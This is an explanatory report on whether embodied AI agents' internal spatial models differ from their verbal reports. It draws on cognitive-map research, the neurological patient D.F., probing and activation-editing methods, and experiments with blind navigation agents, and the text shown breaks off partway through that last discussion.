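# Whether embodied AI agents have internal spatial models distinct from what they say

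## What is an internal spatial model, and how could it differ from what an agent says?

An embodied AI agent is a program that controls a physical or simulated body and uses sensor data to choose its movements. Many now also produce language. For example, an owner might send a household robot to the kitchen. The robot leaves the living room, goes down the hall, steers around a chair and stops at the kitchen counter. When the owner asks where it is, it answers that it is in the hall.

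The robot drove correctly even though its sentence was false. It may have an accurate internal record of its position that its words don't match. It may instead have no record of its position, and just drive towards tiled floor and stop at counters. Or the sentence may describe a camera image from ten seconds earlier, in which case the answer was out of date but otherwise accurate. Finding out whether embodied agents have internal spatial models distinct from what they say requires working out which of these explanations is right for which machines.

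In this report, a spatial model is an internal state that carries information about where the agent, objects or obstacles are, and that the agent uses to act. A network may also contain information about the agent's position that never affects its movements, which does not count as a spatial model. A verbal report is anything the agent states in words or symbols about its position, surroundings or progress, including a map it writes out on request.

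### An estimate, a map and a predictor

Researchers use "spatial model" and its near-synonym "spatial world model" for at least three things. One is an estimate of the current state, for example, that the robot is two metres inside the kitchen door, facing the counter. New sensor readings keep overwriting this estimate. Another is a map that holds the layout of places the robot cannot currently see and is still there when the robot comes back an hour later. A third is a predictor, a function f that takes the state sₜ at time t and a candidate movement aₜ and gives the state that would follow, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

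An agent can have one of these without the others. A robot with only a current estimate can dodge a chair, but it can't plan a detour when someone shuts the hall door. A predictor lets it compare two turns before making either, even in a house it has never seen. A robot with a map but no estimate of its own position has the layout of the house but can't place itself in it.

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, similarly distinguish perceiving the present state from predicting the next one. They tested 15 vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, on questions about simulated scenes. In the main experiment, Qwen2-VL had the highest average accuracy on both perception (67.7%) and prediction (47.5%). The newest models of the time did much better on only some questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90–97% on the relative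 position of objects, but none of the newest models exceeded 70% on locating something by combining several views. The models and their scores are now old, but the unevenness is a good reason not to treat "has a spatial model" as a yes-or-no property.

Gao and colleagues' benchmark scores the answers that models write, even though its title contains the word "internal". In the terms used here, it measures verbal reports, so a model with a good internal estimate would score badly if it put that estimate into words poorly.

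In *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, Luo, Gao and Deng (2025) criticise the field for often treating a spatial world model as an idealised abstraction. Researchers assume that people solve tasks such as mental rotation by running an inner simulation, then count a machine's success on the same task as evidence that it does too. But how people solve mental rotation is unsettled. People with aphantasia, who report being unable to call up mental images, often do about as well at it as everyone else. Some researchers conclude that spatial simulation does not need detailed perceptual content. Luo and colleagues think that people with aphantasia still use this content without being aware of it. On either view, what people say about their mental imagery is a poor guide to how well they will do on the task.

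### Where the idea of a cognitive map comes from

The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the term "cognitive map" famous with his 1948 paper "Cognitive maps in rats and men". He argued that a rat's brain builds something like a map of a maze, and that this map determines which way the rat goes. His opponents thought the rat instead learns a chain of responses to stimuli, each strengthened by reward.

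Tolman's best-known evidence is the sunburst maze. Rats learned a roundabout route to food, then the experimenters blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that a rat with only trained associations should take path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old route, whereas a rat with a map should take something like path 6, which pointed at the food. The rats favoured path 6. Tolman also described a neater experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa, who let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wander a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Later they made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right, even though neither response had ever been rewarded with food or water.

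The sunburst result is weaker evidence for cognitive maps than its fame suggests. During training, a lamp shone along the last stretch of the route, so a rat steering by the lamp could have made much the same choice. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review of the sunburst studies, notes that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up work. It also cites two researchers writing in 1996. Bennett found the concept of a cognitive map no longer useful, and Benhamou thought it was time to abandon the assumption that mammals can form such maps.

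John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel made the idea much more exact in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. The hippocampus is a brain structure in which some neurons fire when a rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) call Tolman's usage loose and ill-defined, and separate maps from two simpler ways of navigating. An animal can follow a cue ("go to the light") or make a fixed movement at a cue ("turn right 90° at the corner"). With a map, which they describe as a set of places linked by distances and directions, it can head for a place it cannot perceive and take any open route.

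On an ordinary day, the household robot could reach the kitchen by following cues, repeating fixed turns or using a map. If the owner shuts the hall door, a robot that relies on cues or fixed turns is stuck unless another cue happens to help, while a robot with a map can go round through the dining room. A correct trip along a familiar route is therefore weak evidence of a map.

An agent can code space egocentrically, relative to its own body, or allocentrically, in a frame fixed to the environment. O'Keefe and Nadel illustrate the difference with a billiard table on which a red ball lies to the left of a blue one. If you walk round to the far side, the blue ball is on the left, so the balls have swapped places relative to your body even though they haven't moved in the room. Similarly, "the counter is one metre ahead" goes out of date as soon as a robot turns, while "the counter is against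 the north wall" stays true. Reaching for a cup needs little beyond egocentric information, but naming the room one is in requires allocentric information.

An agent can turn body-centred information into a position in a fixed frame by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. If it faces direction θ and rolls forward a distance d, it adds d·cos θ to its x coordinate and d·sin θ to its y coordinate. Whenever it turns, it adds the angle of the turn to θ. This requires no landmarks, but errors accumulate. A heading that is wrong by two degrees puts the estimate about 35 centimetres off after ten metres, so the agent eventually has to correct its estimate against something it recognises. In O'Keefe and Nadel's theory, the animal's own movements also supply the distances and directions that connect the places on its map.

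### The agents in question

Whether the kitchen robot has a map depends first of all on how someone built it.

Many robots that drive around buildings use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software that builds a map from sensor readings while working out where the robot is on that map. It estimates both together because each depends on the other. Given all the sensor readings z and motor commands u so far, it computes a probability distribution p(x, m | z, u) over the robot's position x and the map m. The map is often a grid laid over the floor, in which each cell holds the probability that something solid is there. A planner then looks for a path through the empty cells. An engineer can open the map and look at it, so no experiment is needed to learn whether such a robot has a spatial model. But the map may be wrong, for example because furniture has moved, and what the robot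 says may not draw on it.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning is a neural network that receives camera images or other sensor readings, outputs movements, and improves by trial and error on a reward, such as a point for reaching the goal. No one gives it a map. Many of these networks have a memory, a set of activations that carries over from one step to the next, and a map could in principle form there during training. But a set of good habits might earn the same reward without one. Whether these agents have maps is an open empirical question, and language doesn't complicate it for most of them because they never learned any.

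Language models used as agents receive a description of the scene, or images if they are vision-language models, and reply with an action such as "go to the kitchen". Whether they have an internal map is also an open question. The log of earlier observations and actions usually stays in the model's input, so the agent may be navigating by rereading it. In that case the log is both a verbal report and part of the process that selects the next action.

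Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements directly. Developers usually make one by further training a VLM on recordings of robots at work. They don't build in a map here either, and a momentary egocentric estimate might be all the robot needs for a short task at a table, so it is an open question whether a VLA holds anything more lasting. In some designs, one network generates words and another moves the arm, which makes it easier for the words and movements to be inconsistent.

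Robots commonly combine a language model with a separate mapping system. The language model may choose which room to go to, while a SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) system guides the robot there. Such a robot has a map, but the map is outside the language model that produces its speech, so studying the whole robot provides little evidence about what the language model represents.

### What "distinct" can mean

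The claim that an agent's spatial model is distinct from its verbal reports can mean three things, which need different evidence.

"Distinct" can mean that an agent's internal model disagrees with what it says, as when a robot's internal estimate places it in the kitchen but it says it is in the hall. To show this, a researcher needs to measure the internal state without relying on what the robot says, for instance with a probe, a small model trained to read position from the network's activations. A regular pattern of mismatches is more informative than a single one, which proves little because an agent that reports from its own estimate will sometimes make errors.

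An agent's internal spatial model can be distinct from what it says in the sense that one can change without the other. For example, a researcher might shift a robot's position in its internal model by two metres and find that the robot swerves but gives the same answer as before. Or she might replace "I am in the hall" with "I am in the garden" in the robot's text and find that its movement doesn't change. The second result doesn't show that the words are inaccurate. If the words accurately reflect the spatial model, changing the model should change both the words and the movement, but changing the words should not affect the movement.

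"Distinct" can also mean that the spatial model and the process that produces the agent's statements are *in different parts of the system*, such as separate programs, networks or sets of activations. If a robot has a SLAM map and a separate language model, we can tell this from the system's design. It is much harder to establish inside a single large network, because the same activations may affect both what the agent says and how it moves.

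None of these senses of "distinct" guarantees the others. A SLAM program could send the robot's coordinates to the language model every second, so that the map is stored outside the language model but agrees almost perfectly with what it says. A single network could also represent the robot's position correctly but report it wrongly, so that its internal representation and its words disagree even though both are produced by the same network. Much confusion comes from using evidence for one sense to argue for another.

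### Patient D.F.

Neurology has a human precedent in a woman known as D.F., who nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, aged 34. According to Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, she could afterwards see colours and textures fairly well but could not identify even simple geometric figures. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, found that she still moved her hand and fingers accurately towards objects whose size, shape and orientation she failed to perceive.

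The slot test described in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) shows this best. Experimenters set a large slot in a disc at different angles. D.F.'s descriptions of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one, but she could put her hand or a card through the slot without difficulty, and her wrist began to turn the right way as soon as her hand left the starting position. She also failed when she had to show the angle by tilting a plaque with her arm held still, so her difficulty was not just with words. In the terms above, a momentary estimate guided her hand, not a lasting record. Healthy people can still shape their grip to an object's width 30 seconds after it is gone, but D.F. could not do so after two seconds.

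Goodale and Milner explained D.F.'s case with two streams of visual processing in the brain: a ventral stream, badly damaged in D.F., which serves perception, and a dorsal stream, which guides action. R.V., a patient with damage to the parietal lobes, where the dorsal stream runs, showed the reverse pattern. She could tell irregular shapes apart but put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up. Milner also cites an experiment on healthy people in which magnetic stimulation of a dorsal area disturbed both immediate and delayed grasping, while stimulation of a ventral area disturbed only delayed grasping. This experiment provides evidence of both separate change and separate location, but it compared two kinds of grasping and did not test reports.

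The separation is less clean than it first looked. D.F. has dorsal damage as well, and Whitwell and colleagues accept that her card-posting is slightly but significantly worse than that of healthy people her age, but they reply that the gap between her actions and her judgements is still far larger than anyone else's. In *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory*, Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh (2017) call the clean double dissociation "no longer tenable" and think the evidence concerns only elementary, near-automatic action. *Still holding after all these years* (2019) defends the original reading.

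Evidence from healthy people is mixed. Rossetti and colleagues recount experiments in which a target jumped during an eye movement. Participants did not notice the jump, but their hands corrected for it as they pointed. Visual illusions support the theory less well. *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing* cites a large preregistered study that failed to reproduce an often-cited finding that surrounding objects distort people's judgement of an object's size but not their grasp.

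The dispute that the psychologist Thomas Schenk opened over touch and reference frames bears most directly on robots. In *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* (2006), Schenk found that D.F. did well on both perceptual and motor tasks when they required hand-centred information, and badly when they required object-centred information. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), he used a mirror to show her an object that was not where it appeared to be, so her fingers closed on air. Her grip no longer matched the object's size, and he concluded that touch had been making up for her poor vision. Whitwell and colleagues answer that grasping at nothing is a kind of pantomime, which D.F. could never do for objects she had just seen.

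If Schenk's earlier finding is the right explanation, D.F.'s hand movements and her reports differed because the tasks required different spatial information, not because of a split between acting and reporting. The same may be true of the kitchen robot, since steering to a counter requires egocentric information and naming the room requires allocentric information. A fair comparison therefore requires a verbal question about the same quantity the robot uses to steer.

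## How can a spatial model be tested without asking the agent?

Researchers who studied D.F. had to infer what guided her hand from how it moved. Researchers who study an artificial agent can also record the activations in its network, change some of them, and replay the same moment to see what difference the change makes.

A simple invented case helps to compare these methods. A robot drives along a straight corridor that runs 10 m from west to east. A neural network sets the robot's speed from its camera images. The robot's task is to stop at a charger 8 m from the west end, and it usually does. Do any of the network's activations encode the robot's position, and does the robot use them to decide when to stop?

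### Shortcuts, detours and blocked routes

A behavioural test puts the agent in a situation where it would move differently if it were using a map than if it were following a habit. The experimenter may open a shortcut the agent has never taken, close a door on its usual route or force it into a wrong turn. The test doesn't require access to the agent's internals, so it works on both a rat and a commercial robot whose maker keeps its workings secret.

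An agent's success in reaching a goal often has a simpler explanation than an internal map. A robot using a Bug algorithm heads straight for the goal and, whenever it hits a wall, follows the wall until the way is clear. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) compared their trained agents with Bug algorithms in simulated houses, and a version that always knew which way to turn at a wall reached every goal. To provide evidence of a map, an agent therefore has to get round obstacles more efficiently than a mapless rule would, and do so somewhere new. An agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single house succeeded every time in that house but never in another one, because it had memorised the shortest paths.

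Failure is also hard to interpret, as a study of taxi routes shows. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and the compass direction of each move between them, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. These networks have no body and produce only directions, so the study cannot compare how an agent moves with what it says about its surroundings. It does show that a network can navigate well even when its implicit map is very inaccurate.

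For all three networks, the top-ranked next move was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. But legal moves are weak evidence of a spatial model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

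Their own tests cover more than the next move, because the sequence of moves that is possible from only one of two different intersections may be long. The compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that end in different situations, and checks whether the network allows the continuations that fit only one of them. A perfect map would score 1.00 on both tests. The random-walk network scored 0.50 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. The other two networks scored no more than 0.10 on compression and 0.37 on distinction.

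Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route would not fit on the real ones. The resulting map still had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that passed over other streets. To test whether a network with an accurate map could produce this result through occasional errors, they also inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

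The same weakness appeared when the experimenters forced detours. When they replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the shortest-path network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to less than a tenth. The random-walk network was much more robust, with about half its trips still valid when three quarters of its moves were replaced by the legal move it had ranked lowest.

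In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the current intersection from the activations almost without error. They could also determine where each legal move would lead, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections they had held back from fitting. In their view, the network has a highly faithful map but sometimes represents its position on that map incorrectly.

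This happens because the network packs the codes for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so the code for one intersection partly activates many others. Normally the signal for the true intersection is stronger than the others. But Vafa and colleagues' test trips joined places a median of 32 moves apart, whereas training trips began only 9 moves from their destination. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far off, the true signal weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. A count of legal moves would often miss this error, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar codes, so a move chosen for the wrong intersection tends to be legal at the right one too.

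Failures on the compression test arose in the continuations, which took the network into unfamiliar territory, so the test does not measure what it seemed to. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes produced the code for the correct intersection.

This supports the original claim less than it seems to. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the code for the true intersection after every move, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Either something else also goes wrong on detours or the repair was imperfect. Only the random-walk network has the good map. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify just 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, so Vafa and colleagues'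 conclusion still looks right for those networks.

A failed detour can come from a bad map, from losing one's place on a good map, or from choosing badly among the legal moves. The outcome is the same in each case, so finding the cause requires examining the agent's internal states.

### What competence alone can prove

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at varied multi-step goals must contain a predictor of the results of its actions. It also shows how to recover that predictor from the agent's choices, without inspecting its network.

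Their world has a finite set of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it lands in state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the complete state and does not choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then the counter", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Given all this, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

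|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The experimenter gives the robot a series of either-or choices. Suppose the corridor has a sticky door that opens with probability p at each push. The robot meets its goal if it first turns left and then at most k of its next m pushes open the door, or if it first turns right and then more than k of them do. A competent robot picks the likelier option, so it turns right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches when k is about m·p, so the experimenter can estimate p from the switching point. For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.14 for goals of depth 11 and 0.045 for goals of depth 101.

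The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. However, in experiments on a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered probabilities still had a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

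For a robot in a building, the theorem's most important assumption is that the agent sees the complete state. A robot that always sees exactly where it is doesn't need an internal estimate of its position, but most robots have to work their position out. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent plans with it. Since the observer extracts the model from the agent's choices, there need not be any single set of activations that holds it. To apply the theorem to a robot, someone would also have to show that it handles the particular either-or goals that the proof needs, and running errands well is not enough to show this.

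Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extended result holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and after its first choice the agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random, so it only needs to judge the odds at the start. It can reach a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. These results give little reason to expect an agent to keep a running estimate of its position, which the corridor robot would need.

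### Reading position from activations

To look for such an estimate directly, a researcher can record the network's activations at thousands of moments, along with the robot's true position at each, which a simulator supplies. She then trains a probe on part of the recordings and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes

ŷ = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b a constant and ŷ the estimated position. Training chooses w and b so that the squared errors are as small as possible. Nothing the robot says enters into it.

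The usual score is R², which compares the probe's errors with the spread of the true positions:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true positions).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average position has an R² of 0. If the robot's positions are spread evenly along the 10 m corridor, their variance is 10²/12 = 8.33 m². A probe with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.0 m then has an R² of 1 − 1/8.33 = 0.88. Guessing the middle every time would give an RMSE of 2.89 m. R² depends on the length of the corridor as well as on the probe. In a 4 m corridor, where the variance is 1.33 m², the same 1.0 m error gives an R² of only 0.25. Scores from different buildings are therefore hard to compare without the errors in metres.

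A score of 0.88 needs a baseline before it can be good evidence that the network has learned to track position, because position may be easy to read from the camera image itself. If there is a window at the east end, the image gets brighter as the robot approaches it, and even an untrained network with random weights will pass on some of that brightness information. Suppose a probe on such a network has an RMSE of 2.5 m, which gives an R² of 1 − 6.25/8.33 = 0.25. Training then accounts only for the improvement in R² from 0.25 to 0.88, which corresponds to a drop in RMSE from 2.5 m to 1.0 m.

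The baseline can be surprisingly high. Beckmann and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections from the random-walk network's codes with an R² of 0.988, but an untrained network of the same design still gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. A researcher who saw only those lower figures might have taken them as evidence of a rough map.

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, not because the activations encode the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this while studying whether a language network's activations encode parts of speech. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which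 tag. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two look equally good on the real task, but the more flexible probe could have learned almost any labelling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends looking at the difference between the two scores, called selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

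For the corridor, the researcher could divide the floor into strips 10 cm wide, give each strip a random label and train a probe to predict the label. If this probe succeeds nearly as often as a probe for the real position, it has probably memorised what each strip looks like.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task rather trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes ran on an untrained network. If random labels measured only the probe's own capacity, the choice of network should not have mattered. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not cleanly measure how much the probe contributed. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a probe's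 accuracy means something only relative to a stated control, so the researcher has to choose a control that rules out the explanation she is worried about.

In navigation, a probe may succeed because the place is familiar. If the test recordings come from the same corridor as the training recordings, the probe can learn that a blue door means 6 m. The test should use corridors that were not used to train either the network or the probe. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which examines robot-arm models, takes this precaution by testing its position probes on simulated houses left out of the fitting.

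A probe that seems to read position may also be reading elapsed time. If the robot always starts at the west end and drives at the same speed, its position depends only on time, so a probe that reads an internal clock will look like one that reads a map. Varying the starting point and speed separates the two. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* applied the same idea to touch. On ordinary runs, where contact comes at a predictable stage, a probe could tell with 91.3% accuracy whether the robot was touching its target. When the experimenters abruptly moved the object to force contact early or make it slip away, the probe still did well above chance.

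A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks spatial information, because a linear probe misses anything the network encodes in another form. Headings of 359° and 1°, for example, are almost the same direction, but the numbers are far apart. A network may code heading θ as a point on a circle, in which case a linear probe can recover cos θ and sin θ easily but predicts θ itself poorly. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network codes the direction of the destination this way, and they decoded it with a median error of 18.1°.

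A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses what the probe reads. Someone could also train a good probe for the robot's position on the raw pixels of its camera images, and some of that information will survive in the activations whether or not it affects the wheels. Beckmann and colleagues are careful about this. Their probe reads latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, but they have no evidence that the taxi network uses these coordinates as such, so this report does not yet count them as part of a spatial model. By changing the activations, they did find evidence that the network uses the code for the current intersection and the direction of the destination.

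### Changing the activations

In the simplest intervention, the researcher removes the direction w that the probe found from the activations, then runs the rest of the network. If performance collapses, she concludes that the network needed the information, and if performance doesn't change, she concludes that it did not.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a network stores a quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If later layers use the first copy, performance collapses even though y is still there. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the network relies on y. Jiang tested small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After each deletion, a new probe trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the original. On the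 bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a model's accuracy by close to a third without removing any of the information.

Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance, then compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Two larger, pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, but less than 3% when the deleted directions were random. Some of these networks had appeared not to use the information when Jiang deleted only one direction.

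Shifting a quantity is often more informative than deleting it, because the researcher can predict in advance what the agent should do. To make the probe's reading of the robot's position go up by 2 m, she can add a small change to the activations:

h′ = h + 2w/‖w‖².

The probe will now read exactly 2 m further east by construction, but the rest of the network may read position in some other way. An alternative is to subtract the average activations when the robot is at 3 m from the average when it is at 5 m, and add the difference to the activations.

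Beckmann and colleagues tried both approaches in what they call a teleportation test. They stopped the taxi at an intersection one move from its destination, then replaced the code for that intersection with the code for another, from which the destination was one move away in a different direction. A network that uses the code should make the move that would be right from the second intersection. With codes made from averages, it did so in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0% for codes of random intersections and none without the edit. With directions taken from a probe, the success rate never exceeded 59.0%, so a direction that is good for reading a quantity is evidently not always the best one for changing it.

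They did the same for the direction of the destination. When they set this direction artificially, the taxi headed the chosen way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1°. When they deleted it, success on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%, though well over 99% of moves stayed legal. The deletion result by itself would be open to Jiang's objection, but the steering result is strong evidence that the network uses this code to choose its route.

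Swapping activations between runs requires no probe or average. The researcher copies activations from a run in which the robot is at 5 m into a run in which it is at 3 m. This also copies everything else that differs between the runs, such as the time elapsed, so the runs should be as alike as possible. Wijmans and colleagues did this on a large scale by transplanting one agent's whole memory into another.

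A successful edit can be misleading. Jiang cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that an edit can change a network's output as if a quantity had changed, but do so through a pathway that is normally dormant. Such an edit doesn't show how the network ordinarily produces its output. This problem is less likely if the same activations vary naturally with position, and if natural variations as large as the edit go with the same changes in movement.

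The edited activations may also encode a command instead of an estimate. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* separates structures that encode a model's estimate of its current state, such as the angle of its wrist, from structures that encode its action, and warns that probe accuracy cannot distinguish them. In the corridor, the direction of the robot's error can distinguish them. If the activations encode an estimate of position and the researcher shifts it east, the robot will estimate that it is closer to the charger than it is and stop too far west. This is a belief edit, in which the robot corrects for an error that does not exist. If the activations encode a command to keep going, strengthening it will send the robot too far east.

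Richens and colleagues raise the more basic objection that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly after someone edits its world model already assumes that it has a causal model of the world, so the argument may be circular. But the experimenter doesn't have to assume that the agent will adapt. The taxi might have ignored the teleportation or made a random move, and the controls with random intersections show the effect of a meaningless edit. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats an agent's *failure* to adapt as proof that it has no model.

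### Comparing the movement with the report

Suppose the corridor robot can also talk. It is at 3 m, and the researcher shifts its coded position 2 m east, to 5 m. She then runs two copies of the robot from that moment. One drives on towards the charger at 8 m. The other stays put and answers the question "How many metres are you from the west end?" She uses two copies because a single robot that drove first might base its answer on the view from where it stopped. She also runs both copies without the edit, to confirm that the robot normally stops at 8 m and answers 3 m.

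| The robot stops at | The robot answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 5 m | Movement and report both depend on the coded position |
| 6 m | 3 m | Movement depends on it, and the report draws on something else |
| 8 m | 5 m | The report depends on it, and movement does not |
| 8 m | 3 m | The edit failed, or neither depends on these activations |

If the robot stops at 6 m and answers 5 m, its internal model and its report changed together under this edit. They may still be in separate parts of the system, with one sending information to the other. In a network trained on human text, the edit may also have changed an association with words about places, in addition to an estimate of position.

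If the robot stops at 6 m but answers 3 m, its internal estimate and its report can change separately, which is the clearest evidence this experiment can give that they are distinct. This does not mean the robot's reports are unreliable. The report and the estimate agreed until the researcher's edit made the estimate false, and the report is still correct. The robot may be answering from the camera image.

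If the robot stops at 8 m but answers 5 m, the coded position affects its answer but not its movement, so it is not a spatial model in the sense used here. But the robot may use the coded position only when it cannot see the charger. Repeating the experiment with the lights off would test this.

If editing the position estimate changes nothing, the researcher has learned very little, because the next camera image may have corrected the estimate within a fraction of a second, or the network may keep a second copy of the position elsewhere. She can train a new probe on the activations a few steps later to check whether the edit persisted.

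Results will often fall between the rows. A robot that stops at 7 m may be averaging its shifted estimate with what it sees. If a robot stalls or talks nonsense, the edit has probably caused general damage, in which case random edits of the same size should have the same effect.

The comparison is fair only because the researcher asked about the quantity she had shifted. If she had asked "Where are you?", the robot could have correctly answered "In the corridor" both before and after the shift.

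## Do navigation agents trained without language build maps?

Most navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning can't speak, so nobody can compare what they say with how they move. But if one of them has a map, the map must have come from its navigation training or the design of its network, not from text.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent would build a map if nothing in its design encouraged one. They trained agents in digital replicas of real houses. Each agent was a cylinder, 1.5 m tall and 20 cm wide, that could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a general-purpose design. The network's memory held 3,072 numbers, none of which was assigned in advance to a location on a floor plan.

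The agents were blind and had no sense of touch. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all free of error and measured from its starting point. Over about two billion steps of training, it earned reward for reducing its walking distance to the goal.

The agents received their position as an input, so the main experiment can't show that an agent learns to work out where it is. Without the layout of the house, an agent could detect a wall only when it tried to move forward and its coordinates didn't change as they should have.

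In 18 houses that the agents had never been in, they stopped within 20 cm of the goal on 95.1% of trips. To measure efficiency, Wijmans and colleagues used success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · dᵢ / max(dᵢ, lᵢ).

Here N is the number of trips, Sᵢ is 1 if trip i succeeds and 0 if it fails, dᵢ is the length of the shortest path and lᵢ is the distance the agent travels. An agent that walks 16 m to a goal 10 m away scores 0.625 for that trip. Researchers usually multiply the average by 100.

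The blind agents had an SPL of 62.9, compared with 46 for the Bug algorithm that was always given the correct direction to turn at a wall, and 83.0 for an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. The blind agents also spent most of each trip near a wall, probably because touching walls was their only way to find them. A linear probe identified from an agent's memory whether its last move had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%.

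Noticing a collision requires only a very short memory. To test how much the agents relied on older observations, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt their memory from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, a span in which an agent travelled 89 m on average. Because a network trained on full histories may perform badly when given a shortened one, they also trained agents with limited memories from the start. Agents with the largest limit they could manage, 256 steps, still performed worse than the original agents.

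So the agents use information from hundreds of steps ago. This result doesn't show whether that information is about the layout of the house.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

To find out, Wijmans and colleagues had an agent travel from a start S to a goal T in an unfamiliar house. They then copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design and sent that agent from S to T. The second agent had trained separately on trips that began with a copied memory, and its rewards had no effect on the first agent. Neither agent had trained in the test houses, so anything the second agent knew about the house at the outset had to come from the first agent's memory.

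The second agents had an SPL of 85.0, up from 62.9, but only part of this 22-point gain came from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues also trained two control groups of second agents. One group started with an empty memory, and the other started with the memory of an untrained network that had been taken along the first agent's path. The two groups did about equally well, and the agents given the real memory beat them by about 13 points in SPL and 4 points in success rate.

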